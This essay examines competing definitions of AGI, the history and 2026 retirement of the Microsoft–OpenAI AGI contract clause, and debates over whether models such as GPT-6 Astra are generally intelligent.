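Some people have raised the standard since then. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Others have moved on to "superintelligence", roughly AI far smarter than people in most or all ways. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Altman (2026) mentions AGI only twice and warns about a few companies controlling superintelligence. Toner finds "superintelligence" more useful for now because it is still far from existing AI, but she expects it to have the same problem eventually. The reader who complained about stretched definitions of AGI thought this was already happening.

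Others have lowered the standard towards what existing products can do. In October 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already reached AGI, because they could competently do almost any information task that people could put into words. Marcus called this a premature declaration of victory and replied that the models of the time couldn't reliably write a biography without inventing facts, or play high-level chess without illegal moves.

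Brockman now uses "AGI" much more loosely. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of Brockman's September press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Altman's interest in superintelligence and Brockman's announcement, which came less than five months apart, are compatible. A company that treats its current products as AGI needs another word for the much more capable systems it still hopes to build. But the change in AGI's definition matters a great deal to forecasters. Someone who predicted in 2019 that AGI would arrive by 2026 could claim success by quoting Brockman's briefing, even if they had been predicting AGI as Brockman originally described it.

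### A proposal for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, doesn't propose another definition. His framework, called DAF-AGI, assesses how well a definition would work as a public standard. It has five criteria, and a definition can score high, partial or low on each:

- **Testability:** independent examiners could agree on whether a system passes.
- **Breadth:** the definition requires a wide range of abilities, and nobody can change the list after seeing how a system performs.
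- **Autonomy:** the definition makes clear whether the system has to act on its own.
- **Comparison:** the definition specifies which people or what standard the system has to match.
- **Stability:** results keep the same meaning over time.

Aguilera Briones then asks who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether anyone can appeal and who can change the rules. He does not score the answers, because a company's financial interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong. He also refuses to add up the five scores, since a single total would hide the differences the framework is meant to show.

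| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

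He applied the framework to a common argument, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The argument borrows the comparison with a well-educated adult from Hendrycks and colleagues but drops their requirement that AI match that adult across all ten abilities. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under the definition based on a chosen set of tasks. It didn't support the claim under three of the other definitions, and nobody had the evidence about jobs needed to apply the charter's test.

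Part of that evidence is already out of date. The verdict under Chollet's definition relied on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Leading models now solve more than 90%. This doesn't prove that they learn as efficiently as people, but denying it now requires newer evidence. Judgements about which systems meet a definition may be obsolete within months, even though a judgement about the definition itself can last for years.

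The framework is also untested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and wrote the claim he tested, and he acknowledges that others might score the definitions differently. His high testability score for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition looks generous. They describe their scheme as a collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand rather than a fixed dataset, so examiners could reasonably choose different questions. They also adapted tests designed for people, which may not measure the same abilities in machines.

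A good public standard isn't necessarily the best target for a forecast. Aguilera Briones points out that forecasters would give more weight to measures with clear trends, and people concerned with safety might prefer a definition that sometimes gives a false alarm to one that gives a warning too late. But a contract that depends on AGI needs a definition that lets both sides agree on whether AGI has arrived, which is what his framework assesses.

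### How the Microsoft–OpenAI clause began

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI planned to pay its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but was not obliged to.

By 2023, OpenAI's six-member non-profit board was to decide when the company had "attained AGI", according to a company web page quoted by VentureBeat. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. The page used the charter's definition of AGI, so it had the same gaps. OpenAI presented the arrangement as a way to leave AGI and its governance to the non-profit "and the rest of humanity", so its stated purpose went beyond dividing profits.

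It also gave OpenAI a strong bargaining position. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in the company from 2019 onwards, and OpenAI alone could decide when Microsoft's rights to new technology ended. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. A board that wanted to declare AGI could have found a definition that let it do so in good faith.

### The $100 billion threshold

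OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more concrete condition in 2023 but didn't publish it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the news site The Information revealed it in December 2024. Under this condition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

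This condition made an early declaration much harder. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. The condition also protected Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until its technology could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, a declaration before 2030 wouldn't have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

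However, profit is a poor proxy for intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from mediocre AI if it had few competitors, while another could build extremely capable AI and give it away. The Decoder describes the profit test as an addition to the charter's requirement that AI outperform people at most valuable work. Marcus called the definition absurd because, by that standard, Apple's iPhones would have achieved AGI long ago. His objection works only if profit was the whole test, since an iPhone doesn't meet the charter's requirement.

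The wording required systems that were *able* to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about how much a new system would earn before it had earned anything.

### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement (OpenAI, 2025) did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. Much less now depended on the panel's verdict, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and had gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

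OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so a lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and owes its partner 10% of that until a panel confirms AGI. If the panel confirms it at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030, the company saves $15 billion. Both sides would have good reason to argue over whether memory or physical work should count toward AGI.

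The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause with other contracts that depend on uncertain events. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes, increasingly use measurements such as the wind speed at a specific place. When one company buys another that has an experimental drug, extra payments often depend on whether the US drug regulator approves the drug by a certain date. The regulator has to use judgement, as a panel on AGI would have had to, but it has an established procedure and doesn't exist to settle that one contract. The panel would have had no comparable history to guide it.

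Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. Microsoft published the statement on the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon.

### The terms of April 2026

Two months later, the companies replaced the main AGI conditions with dates. The table compares the October terms with those Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April.

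| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud | Until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
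| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The revenue-share payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract. The companies didn't explain the change or say what would happen to the panel. They may have found the AGI condition unworkable, or they may have traded it for something else, since the same agreement let OpenAI sell through Microsoft's competitors.

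Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have required the panel's verification and could have ended the revenue-share payments. By September, under the new terms, Brockman could say "Welcome to the AGI era" without affecting either company's contractual rights. Since nobody had to verify the announcement, it is weaker evidence about the technology than a declaration under the old terms would have been. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI waited for the new agreement, because GPT-6 Astra wasn't public before then.

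Fixed dates prevent disputes about the definition, but they defeat the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licences. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if everyone agrees that one of them is AGI.

OpenAI's charter contains another promise that depends on the definition of AGI. If a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so the promise also depends on a capability forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. That range extends both below and above the charter's threshold, and an easier definition of AGI would raise it. The chance that any particular company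 builds AGI first is lower, and the charter doesn't name anyone to estimate it.

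## Whether current models are general intelligence or a step towards it

Since April 2026, no payment between OpenAI and Microsoft has depended on whether a model is AGI, but people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Some think the best models already have general intelligence. Others see them as a step towards it, with important abilities still missing. Sceptics think that language models won't lead to it, that no machine could ever have it, or that the idea of general intelligence is confused. If a few abilities are missing, forecasters can watch for them, but if language models won't lead to general intelligence, their higher test scores help little in predicting when AGI will arrive.

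### The claims of 2023

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on its tests of an early version of GPT-4. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, the team claimed that the model had a form of general intelligence because it could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. The team was fairly cautious, calling GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of an AGI system.

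Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further that October, in their essay declaring that AGI was already here. They considered a system general if people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things, including things nobody trained it to do, and they argued that language models met that condition. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality is separate from level of skill. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman ability.

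He explains this generality by arguing that a model has to learn a lot about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word of any text. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He argues that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, unlike people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics and play chess.

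By this definition, AGI arrived years ago, and no failure of a current model counts against that conclusion. Few critics deny that language models can attempt almost any task expressed in words, but they don't think this is enough to count as AGI. The claim about language is easier to test, and Inkling 2 Small's failure at the ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence against it.

### The argument in *Nature*

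In February 2026 *Nature* published a more detailed argument by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. As Johnson describes it for the University of California, San Diego, it runs roughly as follows:

- Individual people have general intelligence.
- People recognise it in each other from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
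- Nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person.
- By this standard, the best language models do at least as well as many people.
- Therefore the best language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as having more than superficial skill in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the expert tier requires Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judged that the models of early 2026 had reached the expert tier.

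They reject requirements that people don't meet either, such as mastering every field. People confidently state false memories, so a model's invented facts don't disqualify it. A body isn't necessary, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence.

Philosophers debated the article in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin objected to judging people and machines by behaviour alone. He imagined a look-up table with a sensible reply to every possible message, which would pass any typed test without being intelligent. He argued that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because we know they produce it in much the same way as we do. Similarly, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple was grown, but should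 look harder if many people are making convincing fake fruit.

Nobody could build such a table. There are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible messages of 1,000 characters drawn from a set of 30, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this and says he was making the conceptual point that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being as large as the table. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

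A model can't store an answer to everything, so its success is stronger evidence of intelligence when the questions are less familiar and memory explains less of it. Memory explains least when nobody knew the answer beforehand, but someone has to check that nobody did. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematics problems. According to Huxiu, he deleted the post after the mathematician who maintains the list pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one of them open since 1999, and published proofs that a computer could check.

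Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that people and models aren't comparable black boxes. Engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour without appealing to intelligence, and that to establish AGI, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But no machine could pass that test if its makers understood it completely. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the test would also wrongly imply that nobody was ever intelligent.

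Other objections are harder to answer. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, but accuse critics who bring up physical tasks of bias towards humans. Their own definition has that bias because it is based on human abilities. Will Conner argued that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues reply that a system like the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, could still be intelligent, but Conner's point is that it might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

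*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the long version of a reply in *Nature* and questions whether models do as well as people. It cites an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but people withheld judgement when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while models gave confident answers even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. A test that scored only the ratings would have missed this difference. The experiment dates from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed, but researchers can repeat the experiment to check.

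### The announcements of September 2026

The claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI came without supporting arguments. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman said "I think we're there" at the model's launch on 3 September and left readers to decide for themselves. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

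His colleagues gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu reports that Altman said OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI, but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. He had declared AGI twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but the September post didn't mention this test, and nobody has shown that Astra can pass it. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

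Both men profit if customers believe them, because Brockman's company, OpenAI, sells Astra and Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that trained it. Brockman calls Nvidia OpenAI's preferred partner. Huang's post about AGI also promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. If Huang would have written the post whether or not Astra was AGI, the post isn't evidence either way.

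Investors didn't react to Astra as if the economy was about to change. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg to look at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. By his rule of thumb, they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Astra hardly moved them. This shows that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but Astra could still be generally intelligent, because such a system might spread slowly and investors could be wrong.

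Forrester, a consultancy, judged Astra against criteria it had published in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and it concluded that Astra had reached the first of four stages. Forrester deserves credit for setting the criteria in advance, but the first stage is easy to reach. A system only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", and many people would call such a system narrow AI.

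### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and found evidence of several kinds of ability. Besides the results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, it listed scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests desktop computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

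The society had no results for Astra on some famous tests. It listed only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a system has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. It also noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

Several of the proposed tests need more than a language model. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The robot student test requires a machine to attend a university and earn a degree. Astra can't take the coffee test without a robot. This matters only if a body is part of general intelligence, and Story disagrees with the *Nature* article about that.

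The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the announcements, but the proof came from a more capable internal model. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The result is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence that Astra is AGI.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". If he is right, showing that AGI has arrived will require a set of tests and a rule for combining them.

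### The argument that parts are missing

Many researchers who reject the announcements are still impressed by the models. Their position is roughly this:

- General intelligence requires continual learning, reliability, efficient learning and originality.
- Current models fall short on at least one of these.
- Developers can supply what is missing by building on current models.
- Therefore current models are a step towards general intelligence.

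Continual learning means keeping what one has learned and building on it. Astra invented a shorthand for each game in ARC-AGI-3, but Huxiu points out that it can't build on these inventions from one task to the next. Forrester likewise found that Astra's learning ended with the session. Brockman responds in the Stratechery interview that systems can write notes. He thinks it matters little whether a memory is stored in a notebook or in the model itself, as long as the system adapts to its user. He says notes have worked much better than he would have expected two years earlier.

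Notes probably work well enough for facts but less well for skills. An employee with no long-term memory could look up a client's address but would struggle to become a better negotiator, because much of what people learn from practice is hard to write down. Brockman also said that OpenAI's staff had spent months writing instructions to show its models how to do particular jobs. Some of those instructions now make Astra perform worse, because it can find better methods by itself. This is a sign of progress, but it also means written experience can become less useful when the model changes. A direct test would be to give a system the same job for six months and see whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

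Reliability is easier to put into numbers. The table applies METR's curve to a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, which is about the working week reported for Astra. It assumes that the success rate falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 18 minutes |

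The estimates in the lower rows are rough, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates directly, and Astra's curve may be steeper. People fail at long tasks too, so the fair comparison is with a professional's success rate, not perfection. Still, an AI that succeeds half the time on week-long tasks may need supervision on hour-long jobs.

Everyday examples are consistent with this. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Astra seems better at recognizing when it needs more information, though the evidence here is an example OpenAI chose. In the company's demonstration, the previous model spent 13 minutes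 building a job-search website for someone changing careers, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter.

Chollet and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, consider efficient learning the most important ability. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. He said it would be more compact than a person and would reason better despite having read far less. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. That is a good answer if intelligence means what a system can do now, but not on Chollet's definition.

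The objection covers both a model's original training and what it learns afterwards, and results in 2026 answered only the second part. Astra's results in ARC Prize's games show that a trained model can learn some new things very efficiently. The original training still takes far more data than a person needs. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion pieces of text, most of them words or parts of words. But the child also has an advantage from evolution that is hard to measure, and Chollet's definition takes account of built-in knowledge as well as experience.

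Originality is the hardest of the four to judge. Goertzel told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark. OpenAI had a similar experience when it used a model to improve the design of its chip. A month before the deadline, the engineers decided to keep collecting the model's improvements without studying them. When they later read the changes, they found that many had been on their own list of ideas, though they would never have had time to try them.

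### Famous proofs and ordinary work

Mathematics is the best evidence against the claim that AI can't be original. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's solutions to open problems because the problems were isolated, some had stayed open mainly through obscurity, and the proofs mostly recombined known techniques. The point about obscurity no longer holds, because the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were among the most famous open problems.

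The critics' point about recombination may still hold, but it needs a clearer standard. Experts can study a proof and judge whether it contains an idea that surprised them. But if critics call every new proof a recombination, they have to say the same of proofs by human mathematicians, who also build on known techniques. Solving these problems also doesn't show that an AI can recognise which new questions are worth asking, because people had already chosen the problems as important.

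AI agents still do worse than human professionals on most of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The index measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The model that Brockman and Huang had in mind equaled or beat the professional on about one project in five.

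The human level on this index should be somewhat above 50%, not 100%. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, judges would prefer each person's work about equally often, and ties count as successes. Fable 5.2 is still below that level, but much closer to it than the best agent was a year earlier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had also cited studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but those studies are now a poor guide to what AI can do.

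The gap between mathematics and freelance work exists partly because a computer can check a proof but not a client's taste. The average success rate also doesn't show whether an employer can predict which projects an agent will fail. An agent that always succeeds on 41% of projects and always fails on the rest is very useful if the client can tell them apart beforehand. If the failures are unpredictable, someone has to inspect everything. Anyone who claims that current models match people in general has to explain how the same generation of models could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail on most freelance projects.

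### The argument that language models are a dead end

Marcus doesn't think that adding a few abilities to language models will be enough. His argument is roughly this:

- General intelligence requires reliable performance in situations unlike those in the training data.
- Language models learn statistical patterns from their training data and fail unpredictably outside it.
- More data and computation won't change this.
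- Therefore language models alone won't become generally intelligent.

Whether language models alone can lead to general intelligence depends largely on what "alone" means. The systems of 2026 write and run programs, keep notes and send proofs to a checker. Marcus, who has long argued that developers should combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, could cite these systems as support. Someone else could call them language models with tools and conclude that he was wrong. The success of such systems won't settle the argument until both sides agree on what counts as a new approach.

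In the reply to *Nature*, Marcus and his co-authors also said that language models struggle with reasoning over long periods. This criticism largely no longer applies to software, where models now have time horizons of a working week. The complaint about unreliability has held up better. Marcus (2026) repeats it in *The great Generative AI unraveling* and adds that profits remain elusive, though he allows that the technology may be improving. But a lack of profits doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, because a company could lose money on a generally intelligent system if training it cost too much or competitors forced prices down.

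Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a more mathematical argument in talks in 2023. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability $e$ of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, the chance that an answer of $n$ pieces is right is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If one piece in every 10,000 contained such an error, an answer of 50,000 pieces would be right only 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that this design was doomed. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If the model corrects 99.9% of its errors, the success rate rises to 99.5%. The very long checked proofs of 2026 show that such correction works when a computer can verify the steps. The argument still partly applies where nobody can check the work until it is finished.

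LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that AI has to learn by watching how things move and what effects actions have. Success in mathematics doesn't refute this. A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes, one of the events in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, would be much better evidence against his claim.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the far stronger claim that AGI is impossible by any route. It argues that to build AGI, engineers would have to model systems that mathematics can't adequately model. One reply is that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. A more practical reply is that engineers don't need such a model. Nobody wrote down an adequate mathematical model of English before training a program to write it. This shows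 that engineers can sometimes produce an ability without first having a theory of it, though it doesn't prove that the same method will produce general intelligence.

### The argument that the concept is unsound

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and that people choose definitions to suit their own interests. It does not argue that AGI is far away or impossible. It concludes that nobody should treat AGI as a real goal, because doing so lets executives attract money and avoid accountability while they neglect existing social problems. One example is the claim that AGI will solve climate change, which people have used to excuse AI's own emissions.

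This argument conflicts with Marcus's view that AGI is a meaningful scientific goal and that companies are misusing the term. Both sides can cite the September announcements, in which two executives declared success without defining it. But misuse doesn't make a concept meaningless. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but point out that people can still recognise clear cases on either side, such as a human being and a pocket calculator. Adulthood has no natural boundary either, so lawmakers choose an age at which it begins.

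One part of Hanna and Bender's case is out of date. In June 2025 they described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That describes how developers train the models, but it no longer usefully describes what the models can do, which includes operating a desktop computer and learning unfamiliar games.

A different criticism of the concept comes from psychology. Psychologists speak of general intelligence partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that the debate about AI has largely ignored this research. AI abilities often don't rise and fall together, as Astra's very uneven gains over GPT-5.6 show, so a single number often can't describe them well.

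*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, draws a similar lesson from the history of intelligence testing, in which people were tempted to treat intelligence as a single thing. It calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities". AI may therefore have it in one sense but not in another.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Naming specific abilities instead of "AGI", as Toner advises, also helps show which disputes are only about words. If one person says a model can attempt almost any task put into words, and another says it can't yet do most freelance projects as well as a professional, both can be right. This resolves much of the disagreement between people who think AGI arrived in 2023 and people who think it hasn't arrived. The table applies the same test to other disagreements.

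| Question without the word "AGI" | Kind of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model with notes improve at a job over several months? | Fact | A long trial beside new employees |
| Can AI finish day-long tasks 95% of the time? | Fact | Many more long tasks with measured human success rates |
| Do AI's proofs contain new ideas? | Partly fact | Experts who agree on a standard before reading them |
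| Will systems built on language models learn physical work? | Fact about the future | Robots in unfamiliar homes |
| Does a general mind need a body or goals of its own? | Mostly words | An agreed definition |
| Can behaviour alone show that a machine is intelligent? | Philosophy | Arguments, because both sides can accept the same test results |

Huxiu argues that the disagreement is evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would still be arguing if a model were clearly AGI. That might be true of a system that outperformed everyone at everything, but disagreement isn't a good test of whether a model meets a lower standard. If a system only matched a well-educated adult, people who think AGI requires a body, efficient learning or original ideas would still deny that it qualified, even if they accepted all its test results.
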